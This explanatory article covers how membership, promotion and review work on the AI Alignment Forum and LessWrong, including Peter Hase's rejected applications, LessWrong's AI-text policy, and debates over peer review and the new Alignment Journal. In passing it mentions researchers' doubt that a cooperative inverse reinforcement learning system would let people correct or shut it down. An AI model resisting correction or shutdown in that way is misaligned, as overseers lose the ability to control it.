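# Membership of the AI Alignment Forum and its effect on AI safety discussion

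## What can members and non-members do on the Alignment Forum?

The AI Alignment Forum is a website for discussing research on AI alignment, the problem of getting very capable AI systems to act in line with human values. Anyone can read it, but only its members, a small vetted group, can post and comment there without review. The forum shares its code, database and user accounts with LessWrong, a larger and older site. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where non-members can join almost any discussion, though they usually can't do so on the forum itself.

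LessWrong's main subject is rationality, which its users understand as reasoning in ways that more often lead to true beliefs and good decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the site in 2009 for readers of his essays on the topic. According to the LessWrong guide for new users, he hoped, among other things, that better reasoning would help people think about AI, and AI has since become one of the site's biggest topics.

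In 2018 the developers of LessWrong (Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock) built the Alignment Forum on the same code. They announced a beta on 10 July and launched the site on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. It replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, had maintained. The older forum served one school of alignment research, and the LessWrong team wrote in its beta announcement that it wanted researchers from other schools in the same conversation. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure now runs both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

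In the AI Alignment Forum launch FAQ, the team named averting catastrophe from unaligned AI as its first priority and an online hub for alignment research as the best way to help. It estimated that 50 to 100 people worked in the field and thought no existing site could host discussion among them. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka also called it a core design goal to make it easier for new people to start doing technical alignment research. A forum that few people can post on is poorly suited to that goal, so the team tied it to LessWrong. Established researchers would get their own space, and everyone else could follow and comment on LessWrong.

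### Crossposting, promotion and karma

The published rules date from 2021, when the AI Alignment Forum's team rewrote them as *Welcome & FAQ!*. The same text was still on the forum's site in August 2026, on the page *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*.

When a member posts or comments on the Alignment Forum, the software automatically crossposts the item to LessWrong, where anyone with an account can respond. A LessWrong post or comment appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or an administrator promotes it, and it also stays on LessWrong.

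Authors keep full ownership of work that is promoted to the Alignment Forum and can respond there to every comment on it, even if they aren't members. For a while, the software gave this right only to a post's first author. In 2021, the head of the team called the omission of coauthors a bug and promised to fix it.

Both sites also keep a running total, called karma, of the votes readers cast on someone's posts and comments, and they count it separately. LessWrong displays two figures, a main one that combines votes from both sites and a smaller one for Alignment Forum karma alone. The Alignment Forum displays only its own karma. During the beta, the LessWrong team said the Alignment Forum figure was meant to track more closely what technical researchers think. One of the first people to reply to the beta announcement complained of "even more explicit status stratification" on LessWrong and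 asked the team to at least hide Alignment Forum karma from people who had none.

### The review queue

Until August 2021, non-members could not submit anything on the Alignment Forum itself. The team then opened a review queue, after a researcher whose membership applications had gone unanswered complained in public. Non-members can now submit posts and comments directly on the forum, and an administrator accepts or rejects each one within three days. Each rejection comes with an explanation of at least one sentence.

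Whatever the decision, the submission appears on LessWrong in the meantime, where people can read, debate and vote on it and the author can keep editing it. AI Alignment Forum users who aren't full members see these terms in a notice before they submit anything. Bloom adds in the confirmation message, *AF Non Member Submission Success*, that authors can find their pending submissions on their profile page.

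Submissions appear on LessWrong before the administrators decide whether to accept them to the forum, which also helps the administrators decide. According to the FAQ, discussion of a submission by several members on LessWrong is a sign that it belongs on the forum. The queue doesn't cover posts already published on LessWrong, so anyone who wants one considered has to message the team by chat or email.

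### Members as curators

The head of the team said in 2021 that most users with posts on the Alignment Forum were not members, and that being a member was more like being a curator than an author.

The team's own figures support his claim. The 2021 FAQ said the forum had about 50 to 100 members, and that several hundred researchers had written the roughly two thousand posts and nine thousand comments of its first three years. Even if every member had written something, most contributors must have been non-members.

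Non-members' writing can also appear on the forum, but only members can publish there without review and add other people's writing to it. According to the FAQ, professional alignment researchers don't automatically qualify for membership, partly because the power to add other people's writing requires the trust of the existing members.

Suppose a doctoral student with an established LessWrong account but no Alignment Forum membership spots a gap in an argument that a member has posted on the Forum. She can comment on the LessWrong copy of the post, where users can vote on her comment and the post's author may well reply. None of this appears on the Alignment Forum at first. If another member reads the exchange and thinks other researchers should see her comment, that member can promote it, and it then appears under the post on both sites.

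People who read only the Alignment Forum can now find her objection, and she can answer them there when they respond to it. Their votes start to earn her Alignment Forum karma. She can also vote on forum content and change the totals. A developer explained in the comments under the AI Alignment Forum launch FAQ that people can do this as soon as any of their content is promoted.

She is still not a member, which she can see in the top right corner of the forum's pages. To comment on a different post, she has to go through LessWrong or the review queue again. She also can't promote anyone else's work.

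The part about votes is the least certain. It rests on that 2018 reply and on the beta announcement, in which LessWrong users whose comments an administrator had picked out were promised voting privileges, "but not necessarily posting privileges". The 2021 FAQ doesn't cover whether non-members can vote. A moderator who replied to the question *how does one get invited to the alignment forum* listed votes that convey forum karma among the benefits of membership. The rule may have changed, or the moderator may have summarized it loosely.

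### Who does the promoting

Every member is formally a curator who can promote other people's posts and comments to the forum. In 2021, however, the head of the team said that a few users did almost all of the promotion and most did very little. He was replying to a member who had been surprised to hear members described as curators. That member had occasionally promoted comments but never another person's post. When he wasn't confident enough to decide alone, he sometimes pressed a button that suggests a post for the forum instead.

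According to the FAQ, members can promote any post or comment to the Alignment Forum. But a member of the team once listed only eight people, all moderators or administrators, who could move someone else's post there. Ordinary members could move comments but could only suggest posts, and one moderator usually handled those suggestions. It's unclear whether this restriction still holds. If it does, it partly explains why few members curate even though many are entitled to.

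This system depends heavily on whether those few people are paying attention, and at times they weren't. The moderator who answered the question about invitations conceded that for a period nobody had been actively promoting comments or posts, or adding members, and said he would soon start doing so. The head of the team said in 2021 that a relevant, high-quality comment on LessWrong would usually reach the forum within a day. Both statements are insiders' impressions rather than counts, so they don't show how often good comments are missed. People who use the review queue have a better chance of being noticed, since an administrator then has to look at their submission.

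### LessWrong's own screening

Non-members must also pass LessWrong's own screening of new accounts. Moderators review every first post and first comment before it goes live, looking for probabilistic reasoning, a clear introduction and some awareness of earlier arguments on the topic. According to the LessWrong guide, newcomers who write about AI face a particularly high standard, and this group includes nearly everyone who arrives because of the Alignment Forum. Moderators display rejected submissions on a public page, without usernames, so that others can check their decisions. After approving a submission, they tend to watch the next few before they trust the account fully.

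LessWrong tells new users that a first post is like a university application. It initially limits them to three comments a day and one post a week, and loosens the comment limit as they gain karma. Soon after the team began checking every new comment in 2023, a moderator estimated that they were rejecting about nine a day, while two or three a day from fairly new users met the site's standard.

This screening seems to conflict with the review queue's 2021 promise that a submission appears on LessWrong immediately. That promise makes sense for an account that LessWrong has already approved. For a new account, the later rule presumably applies, because the two sites share one database and LessWrong holds back all first submissions. An academic who signs up to answer a single Alignment Forum post may therefore face two reviews, the first by the standards of a rationality site.

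The moderators' workload has grown a lot since then. Lightcone Infrastructure reported in December 2025 that the amount of new content on LessWrong had more than tripled, and that much of it broke the site's policy on AI-written text. The team responded with automated detection and new moderation tools, which it says cut processing time by about 40%.

In early 2026 LessWrong tightened the policy. Text now counts as model output if a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) wrote it, even if a person edited it afterwards, or if the model substantially revised a person's writing. Light editing, code and help with research don't count. Authors have to put model output in a block labelled with the model's name, or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. Software scores the rest of each post and automatically rejects the post if the score is above a certain threshold.

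The team admitted that it had enforced the old rule mostly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones. The automatic rejection now applies to both groups, at a lower threshold than before. It should also apply to Alignment Forum members, since every Alignment Forum post is also a LessWrong post.

How much AI editing requires a label is a judgement call. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, dictates drafts, has a model clean them up in his own style and then edits the result. He objected that the policy as written would force him to label several widely read posts as AI text. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and that light editing of a dictated transcript needs no label.

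By August 2026, the older LessWrong policy page had a stricter rule for newcomers, under which first-time writers may not use any AI text output in their submissions. AI agents can post only together with a person who puts real work into the text and vouches for it, and the primary author must be an existing human account. The one exception is that an agent may submit without a human collaborator if it has little-known information and believes that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future.

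## How have people become members?

People become members of the Alignment Forum when its administrators invite them. The administrators have described several times what they look for but have never set a fixed test. The forum's predecessor also admitted members by invitation, though it gave outsiders a clearer way to become members.

### The 2015 forum

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in late 2014 for a small group. Anyone could read it, but only invited people could write on it. Benja Fallenstein warned in the original post, *Welcome!*, that outsiders would probably have to wait until early 2015 at the earliest. Many early users came from a closed email group on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose between actions) or had written about related topics on LessWrong, according to Patrick LaVictoire's *Welcome,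 new contributors!* (2015).

MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) announced the forum's public launch that March, after several months of private use. The organizers had taken advice from the founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, and planned a similar tiered system for outside contributors. Anyone who signed up with a Facebook account could submit a link, such as one to a post on their own blog. At first, only members would see it. After one member liked it, members could reply, and a second like would make it public. Outsiders who had linked to a few good pieces of their own work would be invited to join.

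The administrators still had to decide what counted as good, and they said the details would change. But an outsider at least knew that two likes were enough to get a contribution published. The Alignment Forum's team didn't adopt a threshold like this.

### Invitations from 2018

During the beta in July 2018, a few administrators could invite new members. Raymond Arnold wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) that the team was still discussing what would happen after launch. Many first-day posts came from participants in MIRI's summer fellows programme, who had spent the day writing up ideas for the new forum.

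By the launch in October, the team was talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. It wanted one moderator from each who could invite people, because they would know the field and their own colleagues better than the site's designers did. Regular LessWrong contributors and full-time researchers in neighbouring fields could also apply through a short form on the forum. Habryka announced that the site would automatically recommend people to the moderators if their writing was often promoted to the forum and they had earned a lot of karma from its members. He didn't say how many promotions or how much karma this would take, and a recommendation didn't guarantee an invitation.

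It's hard to tell how much of this plan the team carried out. The team promised to name the four organizations' moderators in the launch FAQ once it had confirmed them, but the FAQ still doesn't name them. The later list of eight people who could move other users' posts to the forum includes Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, and Rohin Shah, who was at CHAI when the forum launched. So researchers from at least two of the four organizations became moderators or administrators. It's unclear whether they could also invite members on their own.

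At launch, the team estimated the membership at about 50 to 100 people, the same as its estimate for the whole field, and said it would grow "rarely and slowly". Going by these estimates, the first members may have included a large share of everyone working on alignment, and most later members were people who had not yet entered the field at launch or whom the founders didn't know.

### What the moderators looked for

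One new member asked a moderator why they had been accepted, since other people wanted to know what it took. The moderator replied that he had gone through a batch of old applications shortly before the summer fellows' annual writing day and had approved three or four people, if he remembered correctly. He expected people to get in by writing good comments on LessWrong that someone then promoted to the forum, by having a name he already recognized from alignment work he thought was good, or by coming to an event whose participants the moderators thought should be members.

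For people on the first route, he planned to read their comments on Alignment Forum posts and ask himself, "would I reliably promote content like this?" He said he found it hard to explain what made a comment helpful or insightful. The other two routes depended more on who the moderators already knew or had met.

He was taking over after a period when nobody had handled promotions or new members. This had blocked both steps of the first route, in which outsiders needed promoted comments to show the moderators and then an invitation from one of them.

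The first route was unpredictable even with moderators. In 2019 a LessWrong user who wasn't a full member complained that his posts seemed to be chosen for the forum haphazardly. Only his comparison of decision theories had made it, although he thought three of his other posts were more relevant. He couldn't tell whether every moderator had read and rejected those posts or whether they had been overlooked. He asked the moderators to explain how they chose posts or give him more control, and said he would apply for membership if he had to. Failing that, he wanted the team to remove all his writing from the forum so that his profile there wouldn't give visitors a misleading impression of his work.

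A team member answered that the posts had more likely slipped through. Someone who could promote posts agreed, and said he did it "pretty haphazardly". He wasn't sure he had ever promoted a post he hadn't known about before it was published. If other moderators worked the same way, authors with friends among them had an advantage, even on the route that was supposed to depend only on the writing.

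### Peter Hase's applications

Peter Hase, a doctoral student who worked on interpretability (the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs), made the best-documented attempt to join. He described it in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), and the forum's moderators replied at length in the comments. They agreed with almost all of his account of what had happened but disagreed with him about what it meant.

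Hase applied twice through the website in 2020. He heard nothing after the first application, so in the second he added that he did interpretability research and was partway through his PhD, but again nobody answered. By then he and Owen Shen, who was already a member, were writing a long survey of interpretability papers, with summaries of 70 of them. Shen knew one of the moderators and asked him about Hase in December. The moderator suggested that they post the survey on LessWrong and said he could promote it from there. They declined because Shen could publish it on the forum from his own account.

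Hase then applied a third time, explained that he was working with a member, and once more got no reply. A week before they published the survey in April 2021, Shen wrote to a moderator again. Hase learned only then, about six months after his first application, that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators noticed them.

When the survey appeared, the forum listed Hase as an author, but the software bug that affected coauthors kept him from replying to comments there. A moderator had offered to promote any replies he wrote on LessWrong, and Hase acknowledged that this would have solved the problem. Shen answered the comments instead and made the corrections.

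A week or two later, Hase asked through Shen whether the survey had changed anything. The moderator said no, and that Hase's posts would do just as well on LessWrong and most of them would probably reach the forum anyway. Nobody on the team was responsible for admitting members, and the moderator didn't want to decide alone. He promised to ask the others, but soon wrote that he would be too busy for a few weeks and suggested trying someone else. Hase decided to write his public complaint instead.

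Oliver Habryka, who led the team, apologized for the experience. He said that the team didn't answer applications individually but considered them when planning a round of invitations, and that "information submission" might be a better name for them. This fits what the other moderator did before the fellows' writing day, when he approved a few people from a pile of old applications. The form also warned that the forum accepted very few new members, and it asked people to link to their work for the team to consider in future decisions. Still, Hase had pressed a button to submit an application and reasonably expected an answer.

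Habryka blamed the slow replies mostly on his own team. Shen had written to Ben Pace, one of the developers, on Facebook Messenger, and Pace had treated the messages as a casual chat between friends while busy with other projects. According to Habryka, the forum's chat button would have reached an administrator, usually within a day. Hase had never realized what the button was for, and Shen had disabled it years earlier and forgotten about it.

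In the same exchange, Habryka wrote that the team basically never invited anyone unless it trusted them a great deal and they had a long record of alignment work that it considered good. Hase pointed out that this was stricter than anything on the application form. He asked for an acceptance rate or examples of a sufficient record, and asked whether his own was good enough.

Habryka gave no rate or examples, but he answered the question about Hase. The team had considered Hase and decided that he didn't yet meet the bar, although Habryka thought the survey was great. The team would probably need to see more papers closely related to alignment, or excellent references from people in the field, to change its mind.

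Habryka then conceded that the moderators might have a blind spot about this kind of research. Interpretability researchers can publish in ordinary computer science journals, so he hadn't seen much of their work, and the other moderators probably hadn't either. He had recently come to think the work was more important than he had believed, and said he might later feel "really silly" about the refusal. If a moderator has to recognize an applicant's name, a good reputation in a literature the moderators don't follow helps little. Hase may well have been below the bar by any standard, but the people who turned him down weren't sure they could judge.

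### How the review queue came about

The review queue came out of the same discussion, though Habryka opposed it at first. He had been considering one for a while but expected to reject most submissions. Authors might spend dozens of hours on a post only to have it rejected, and he thought this would upset them more than being told at the start to post on LessWrong. Explaining every decision properly would also take two or three people working full time.

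Hase replied that one sentence per rejection would be enough. He argued that people who knew in advance to expect only that could hardly be angrier about a short reason than about none. He cared most about being able to ask for a decision. Under the existing system, he could only post on LessWrong and hope that someone noticed.

Habryka then outlined a trial with much the same rules as the current queue. It met most of both men's concerns, since even a rejected author would get a one-sentence reason and some readers and comments on LessWrong. Another participant suggested that members share the reviewing to make it faster. Habryka preferred that only the team review submissions until they understood what problems came up.

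He thought the team could probably handle the work and said he would undo the change if it couldn't. The queue opened in August 2021.

In the sketch, Habryka also wanted to tell people who submitted something to the queue that an administrator might make them full members after they had taken part in discussions this way. He didn't offer trial memberships, which Hase had also suggested, because he expected people who failed a trial to be disappointed or angry. The queue gave outsiders a new way to show the administrators their work, but the administrators still decided whom to invite and when.

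### The present criteria

The team set out the current criteria in *Welcome & FAQ!*, its 2021 rewrite of the rules. It advises would-be members to produce a lot of very good alignment work, post it on LessWrong and join the discussions there. The administrators follow activity on both sites and may well offer membership to someone whose contributions regularly reach the forum.

The 2018 FAQ had no separate answer for people who work on alignment professionally. The new FAQ says that even great professional work may not be enough for membership, and that the team is likely to offer it only after "multiple existing Alignment Forum members are excited to see" their work.

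This criterion is closer to a stated test than anything Hase had to go on, and it makes clear that a good job or a strong paper isn't enough. But the team doesn't say how many members count as "multiple" or how they should show their excitement. The team presumably learns of that excitement from promotions, votes and conversations. A researcher whose work current members rarely read, which may have been true of Hase, could have trouble meeting the criterion however good the work is.

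The same FAQ, which the AI Alignment Forum still showed in August 2026, repeats the membership figure from 2018. The figure is little help in judging growth, since it would still be true if the membership had doubled from 50 to 100. It may also be out of date, as the page still lists the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, among the organizations that support members' research. Readers complained years ago that the page's advice for beginners was stale, and someone on the team replied that he had been meaning to update it.

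If the Forum still has roughly 100 members, membership has become much more exclusive relative to the field. In 2018 the team thought there were as many members as alignment researchers. Far more people work on alignment now, so most of them would not be members.

According to the FAQ, an independent board oversees major decisions about the forum. The board includes representatives of large alignment research organizations and some people independent of them. The FAQ doesn't mention the board having a role in choosing members, and neither Hase nor the moderators mentioned one when they discussed his refusal.

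The team doesn't appear to have published the names of the board's members, a more recent count of the forum's members, or the number of applicants it has accepted. There is also no public sign that it changed the admission rules in 2025 or 2026, when it was tightening LessWrong's policy on AI-written text.

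## Why is membership restricted, and does that secure quality?

The founders restricted membership mainly because the researchers they most wanted on the forum said they wouldn't use an open one. Habryka wrote in 2021 that the people he consulted before launch had "almost universal consensus" on this and thought poorly of nearly every open internet forum. He said the restriction was almost the whole value of the new site for those researchers.

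Membership is restricted to save readers' time. Nobody can check everything written about alignment, so researchers gain a lot from a site where any given post is probably worth reading. According to a comment under *Welcome & FAQ!*, researchers should be able to trust that everything on the forum will interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives", meaning good work that the filter leaves out. Habryka added that people link to the forum more readily when they can assume visitors will find only good material there.

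The founders could be strict because work that doesn't reach the forum stays on LessWrong, where people can still read it, answer it and promote it later. A poor post on the forum wastes a little of every reader's time and makes them less likely to come back. If this is right, it makes sense to leave out several decent posts to avoid showing one bad one.

Someone who helped design the forum gave another reason for restricting membership: opening a forum is much easier than closing it again. An open forum might do well for a while and then slowly get worse, and the team would have to decide which existing participants to shut out. He admitted that he might be wrong about the danger, since the comments on LessWrong were pretty good. He said the standard for members was so hard to pin down because the team found it difficult to tell who was suitable, so it kept the bar high and tried to make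 membership matter as little as possible. He thought this was "obviously" not working very well. By the end of the discussion with Peter Hase, the rejected applicant, he was fairly convinced that outsiders needed a better way in, though he didn't know how to provide one without a lot of extra work.

The evidence for a consensus among researchers is Habryka's recollection, and the team doesn't seem to have published whom it asked or what they said. But with only 50 to 100 people in the field, the forum would have failed if most of them had refused to take part, even if their fears were unfounded. The consensus was therefore a good reason to launch a restricted forum in 2018, but it is a weaker reason to believe that the restriction improves the discussion. Habryka ranked the comment sections on LessWrong, which are open to anyone who passes its screening, among the best on the internet, though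 generally below the Alignment Forum's. This is his impression, and nobody appears to have tested it by comparing comments from the two sites.

### Why the team tied the forum to LessWrong

A restricted forum can easily end up empty. Habryka said that earlier online forums for alignment had usually failed because they never got enough regular participants. It's hard to get people to check several websites. Many of the researchers he hoped to attract already read LessWrong, so sharing its audience solved much of this problem.

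The team had surveyed everyone it invited to the 2018 beta, and 34 people replied. It asked whether the integration with LessWrong would make them contribute more or less to the Alignment Forum, on a scale from 0 to 6, where 3 meant that it didn't matter. The mean was 3.7, the median was 3, and only one person answered below 3.

Those figures imply that at least half of the respondents chose exactly 3. At most 16 people expected to contribute more because of the link, and most respondents hadn't used the site for long when they made their predictions. The team didn't report how many invitees ignored the survey, and people who disliked LessWrong may have been less likely to accept an invitation or to reply. Still, the result suggests that the link wouldn't drive away many of the people who had been invited. The question wasn't about restricted membership, so the answers don't show whether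 restricting it was a good idea.

The same respondents' predictions of how much they would write added up to about one post and three comments a day. The team promised to check these predictions a year later but doesn't seem to have published the comparison. *Welcome & FAQ!* gives totals that average roughly two posts and nine comments a day over the first three years. These include several hundred contributors, most of them non-members, so they can't show whether the 34 wrote as much as they predicted. The totals are consistent with Habryka's view that the forum needed LessWrong's larger population to stay active.

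Hase worried that the link would lead people to associate alignment research with the rationalist community and its place in American culture wars, which could hurt the field if AI safety ever became a partisan issue. Habryka agreed that the concern was valid and said it was one of the issues the team had discussed most with people before launch, but that the link had still seemed worthwhile.

Hase suggested splitting the forum into one channel for members and another for new posters, so that members could pick out good newcomers without going to LessWrong. Habryka again feared losing the critical mass of participants, and he thought LessWrong's culture was healthy for alignment research. But he said the biggest obstacle was staffing, because the team was already swamped and sharing code and data with LessWrong saved it a great deal of work.

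### Trial memberships and the queue

Before launch, the team also considered trial memberships and a conventional submission queue. It asked researchers and online commenters who had used such systems, and Habryka reported that almost all of them had hated the experience. Both systems would also have taken moderator time that the team didn't have.

He thought people would resent a failed trial because they hate having something taken away. He drew on his own internships, where employers had told him clearly that a job offer was very unlikely, and he was still frustrated with them when none came. Hase asked whether a failed trial was worse than never getting one, since outsiders were already shut out by default. He also said a community's refusal to run trials made him suspect it was unhealthy or didn't want to grow, though he accepted that he could be wrong.

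Habryka objected to a queue because he generally preferred to give people some benefit as early as possible, and posting on LessWrong brought votes and replies immediately. Hase replied that giving people even a one-sentence reason would anger them less than giving none, which implied that each bit of recourse the team added would help.

The team adopted a queue within months, as Hase seems to have wanted. It isn't the kind Habryka had objected to, because submissions also go straight onto LessWrong.

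The forum still advertised the queue five years later, so the work was probably manageable. Habryka had worried about the workload, but before the queue opened he was getting only one or two requests a month to promote something and thought he could handle ten times as many. Few people knew they could ask, though. It is unclear whether the queue made rejected authors less angry, because the team hasn't published how many people use it, how many get in or what they think of it.

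### Shared background

The team's second reason for vetting members and submissions heavily, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*, is to let researchers with a "shared technical and conceptual background" work together and develop good norms. Someone discussing a new idea for overseeing AI systems doesn't want to explain each time why anyone thinks AI could be dangerous.

Habryka wrote in 2023 that when the forum began in 2018, basically everyone in alignment had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. By 2023 this was no longer true, and LessWrong was tightening its standards for new users. One user pointed out that it would be odd to require people to read the Sequences before posting about interpretability on the Alignment Forum.

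Habryka replied that he personally preferred to read about interpretability from people who knew the Sequences. He argued that the subject calls for probability theory, an understanding of causality and philosophy of science, and that most machine learning researchers don't learn enough of these. He didn't mind if someone had learned them elsewhere. This position is more reasonable than requiring a particular set of essays, but it's harder to apply, because a moderator can easily recognize familiar vocabulary and may miss the same understanding in someone who learned it in a statistics department.

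Habryka also wrote that the forum "was never intended as the central place for all AI Alignment discussion", and that the goal had been to have any public place for it. This is hard to reconcile with his team's launch announcement, which described "a single online hub" for conversations about all ideas in the field. *Welcome & FAQ!* used nearly the same words in 2021. Perhaps the difference mattered little when the whole field could fit on one small forum. By 2023 it no longer could, and Habryka said he rather wished alignment researchers had another forum, so that his team would be freer to shape the culture of its own.

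He expected to make changes within months. The team might rename the forum, start a broader and more independent one, or close it and let others replace it. There is no sign that it did any of these. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, appeared on both LessWrong and the forum as usual in November 2025. The forum was still running under its own name in September 2026, when the Alignment Journal, a new academic journal, introduced its editors there.

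The same 2023 discussion shows how hard it is to count false negatives. A user who couldn't post on the Alignment Forum complained that decent posts about AI were getting lost on LessWrong, and listed several he thought deserved more attention. Another user had read one and thought it was bad. He didn't want to keep repeating an old argument with authors who hadn't read the basic material. The first user withdrew that example but stood by another. If LessWrong readers are skimming more, as the second user said he was, work that doesn't reach the Alignment Forum is more likely to be overlooked, which weakens the founders' case for a strict filter. The volume of new writing on LessWrong has grown a great deal since.

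### A comment that moderators moved

Moderators also remove content from the Alignment Forum after publication. One case followed a debate between Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, about whether advanced AI would pose a danger. A commenter mocked the reasoning of "these people". He wanted to make them read a book about metaphor, and joked that anyone stupid enough to argue that way might not be smart enough to build anything dangerous. A moderator moved the comment so that it appeared only on LessWrong.

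The moderator thought there was a valid objection behind the joke. The commenter could have argued that the problem called for a different style of reasoning and explained why, but that would have taken a long time, while saying you aren't convinced takes one line. The moderator had been thinking about how often pointing out a fundamental obstacle "can look a lot like low-effort criticism".

The moderator saw this as a problem for the whole forum, because many research programmes look fundamentally flawed to people who work on others. His example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns what a person wants by working with them. Some researchers doubt that such a system would reliably let people correct it or shut it down. He thought they should have a place to make that case in detail but shouldn't raise it under every post on the method, because then researchers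 from competing programmes wouldn't be happy on the same forum.

The commenter agreed with the principle. He hadn't meant to post on the Alignment Forum, and said he had never paid much attention to how crossposting worked. So the filter worked here, and nobody lost access to the comment. The case also shows that vetting people in advance doesn't guarantee the quality of what they write, since the forum's reputation for quality depended on a moderator noticing the comment afterwards.

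This case is easy because the comment was an insult. The moderator's rule would be harder to apply to a short, polite objection to an assumption that most members share. If the critic has to write a full essay before the objection counts as serious, while supporters can just build on the assumption, it will get less criticism than it should.

### Do votes and comments amount to peer review?

In 2018 the founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have built a journal or a conference, but they thought an online forum could provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. Three years later, the team's *Welcome & FAQ!* listed "distributed rating of quality (i.e. 'peer review')" among the advantages of a forum.

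Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that votes and comments on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the EA Forum (a discussion site for effective altruists) are no substitute for peer review. His main argument was that many communities have tried hard to find the best way to sort true claims from false ones, and nearly every academic discipline has settled on peer review. A small group that thinks it has found something better is therefore probably wrong, even if nobody can refute its reasons.

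He also suggested some reasons why forums do worse. Commenters often aren't experts, and authors can ignore them because they can't prevent publication. A dispute may go six replies deep without being settled, and then the post stands and hardly anyone reads the argument. Finally, the whole community may accept claims that nobody has defended rigorously to outsiders.

The first of these applies less to the Alignment Forum than to the other two sites, since the team selects its members partly for expertise. The others apply fully, because members can publish whatever they like and no author has to answer a good objection.

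Cohen thought a weak claim could spread when someone writes a post that makes it feel plausible, readers call it "worth looking into", and others hear this often enough to assume it's probably right. Soon people would be doing research that depends on it. His example was the belief that advanced AI systems trained to imitate people would probably kill everyone. He thought this was false and said he knew of no peer-reviewed defence of it.

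He considered the objection that concern about AI risk would never have started if everyone had waited for peer review. He answered that researchers should investigate unreviewed ideas that would matter if true, while policymakers and funders should rely on peer-reviewed work. He rejected the common excuse that outside reviewers wouldn't understand the subject, because a journal had already published his own argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

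His evidence that the forums overlook good work came from his own research. In a paper at a leading AI theory conference, he had proved that a certain kind of agent could reach at least human-level intelligence without aiming to kill everyone, if its designers set one parameter high enough. The Alignment Forum post about the paper got 22 upvotes and one comment.

The most popular reply came from someone who had put another of Cohen's papers on a syllabus. He thought the theorem's assumptions made it much less relevant than Cohen's summary implied, and that making such assumptions to get a tractable result was a typical academic failing. He conceded that most people in AI safety hadn't read the paper and that few had the background to, but he was confident that enough qualified people had seen it to notice if it contained a major result. Another commenter said that most work relies on equally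 strong assumptions, and that Cohen had at least stated his.

The reply had claimed that the agent needs a human mentor with access to the truth about the world. Cohen answered that this got the paper wrong, because the theorem assumes nothing about the mentor, who "could be a two-year-old or a corpse". The critic noted the dispute in his comment but stood by it. Cohen explained his point again and later asked whether the critic was satisfied, but apparently got no answer. He couldn't understand why readers kept upvoting a comment with errors that they could check.

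Both men may have had a point. Conference reviewers had judged the paper good enough to publish, and the critic was mostly asking whether it mattered for real AI systems, which a proof can't settle. But the exchange went much as Cohen had predicted. The technical disagreement ended unresolved, though a reader could in principle have settled it by checking the paper, and the votes still favoured one side.

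### The Alignment Journal

In 2026 a group of alignment researchers started the Alignment Journal, partly because they saw similar problems. They wrote in their first announcement that online forums avoid the slowness of academic publishing but generally can't certify quality, and that hype can draw attention to the wrong work. In April they wrote more bluntly about informal venues in the journal's plans, naming the Alignment Forum as an example. They said a few pieces attract deep scrutiny, but feedback is "extremely uneven and illegible", and all but the most popular work often gets no deep expert review.

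The Journal's editors find suitable reviewers and pay them, whereas a forum depends on experts choosing to comment. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, or twice that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. A reviewer would earn $600 for delivering a standard review of a 20-page paper a week early. The founders expected to spend about $3,000 per paper and said they would change or drop the payments if these had bad effects.

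Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper with its authors, so that they can be honest. If the editors accept the paper, the journal publishes the reviewers' names by default, along with one reviewer's summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely audience. This would give readers much more information than a vote total. The founders tried such summaries on the proceedings of a 2025 alignment conference. They had expected fights between authors and reviewers, but there were very few.

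The Alignment Journal has eight senior editors. Some have long worked on alignment, while others come from fields such as theoretical neuroscience and electrical engineering. This mix partly provides the outside scrutiny that Cohen wanted. The editors ask whether a paper is correct, whether it improves understanding of intelligent systems, and whether it would be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

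The journal's founders will turn away much of what appears on the Alignment Forum, including most essays about research agendas, surveys without deep synthesis, and interpretability findings that don't support a formal claim. As a rule of thumb, the forum welcomes anything worth mentioning to a colleague in the lab. The journal's reviewers could therefore check some of the field's more finished theoretical work, but informal arguments would still depend on votes and comments for scrutiny. The founders also plan to announce submissions on the Alignment Forum, among other places, so that researchers can volunteer to review them.

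MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal opened to all authors on 22 October 2026. Its home page lists four papers under review and no published ones. The four papers need nine reviewers in total and have three.

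## Has restricted membership made AI safety discussion insular?

Critics who call AI safety insular may mean that outsiders can't take part in its discussions, that they could but don't want to, or that people in the field talk mainly to each other. The membership rule most directly affects whether outsiders can take part, and the critics' case on that point is fairly weak. They have better evidence that some academics stay away, though much of it concerns LessWrong's culture rather than the rule. The evidence that people in the field talk mainly to each other comes mostly from reporting on their social ties and from a study of who writes papers with whom, and the Alignment Forum is a small part of both.

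### Can outsiders take part?

Peter Hase and Oliver Habryka debated in 2021 whether the forum was more closed than an academic venue. Hase, who had just failed to become a member, held that academic discussion is open in the sense that matters, because anyone can submit a paper, attend the conference if it is accepted, and join the conversation. He said it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get his survey onto the forum.

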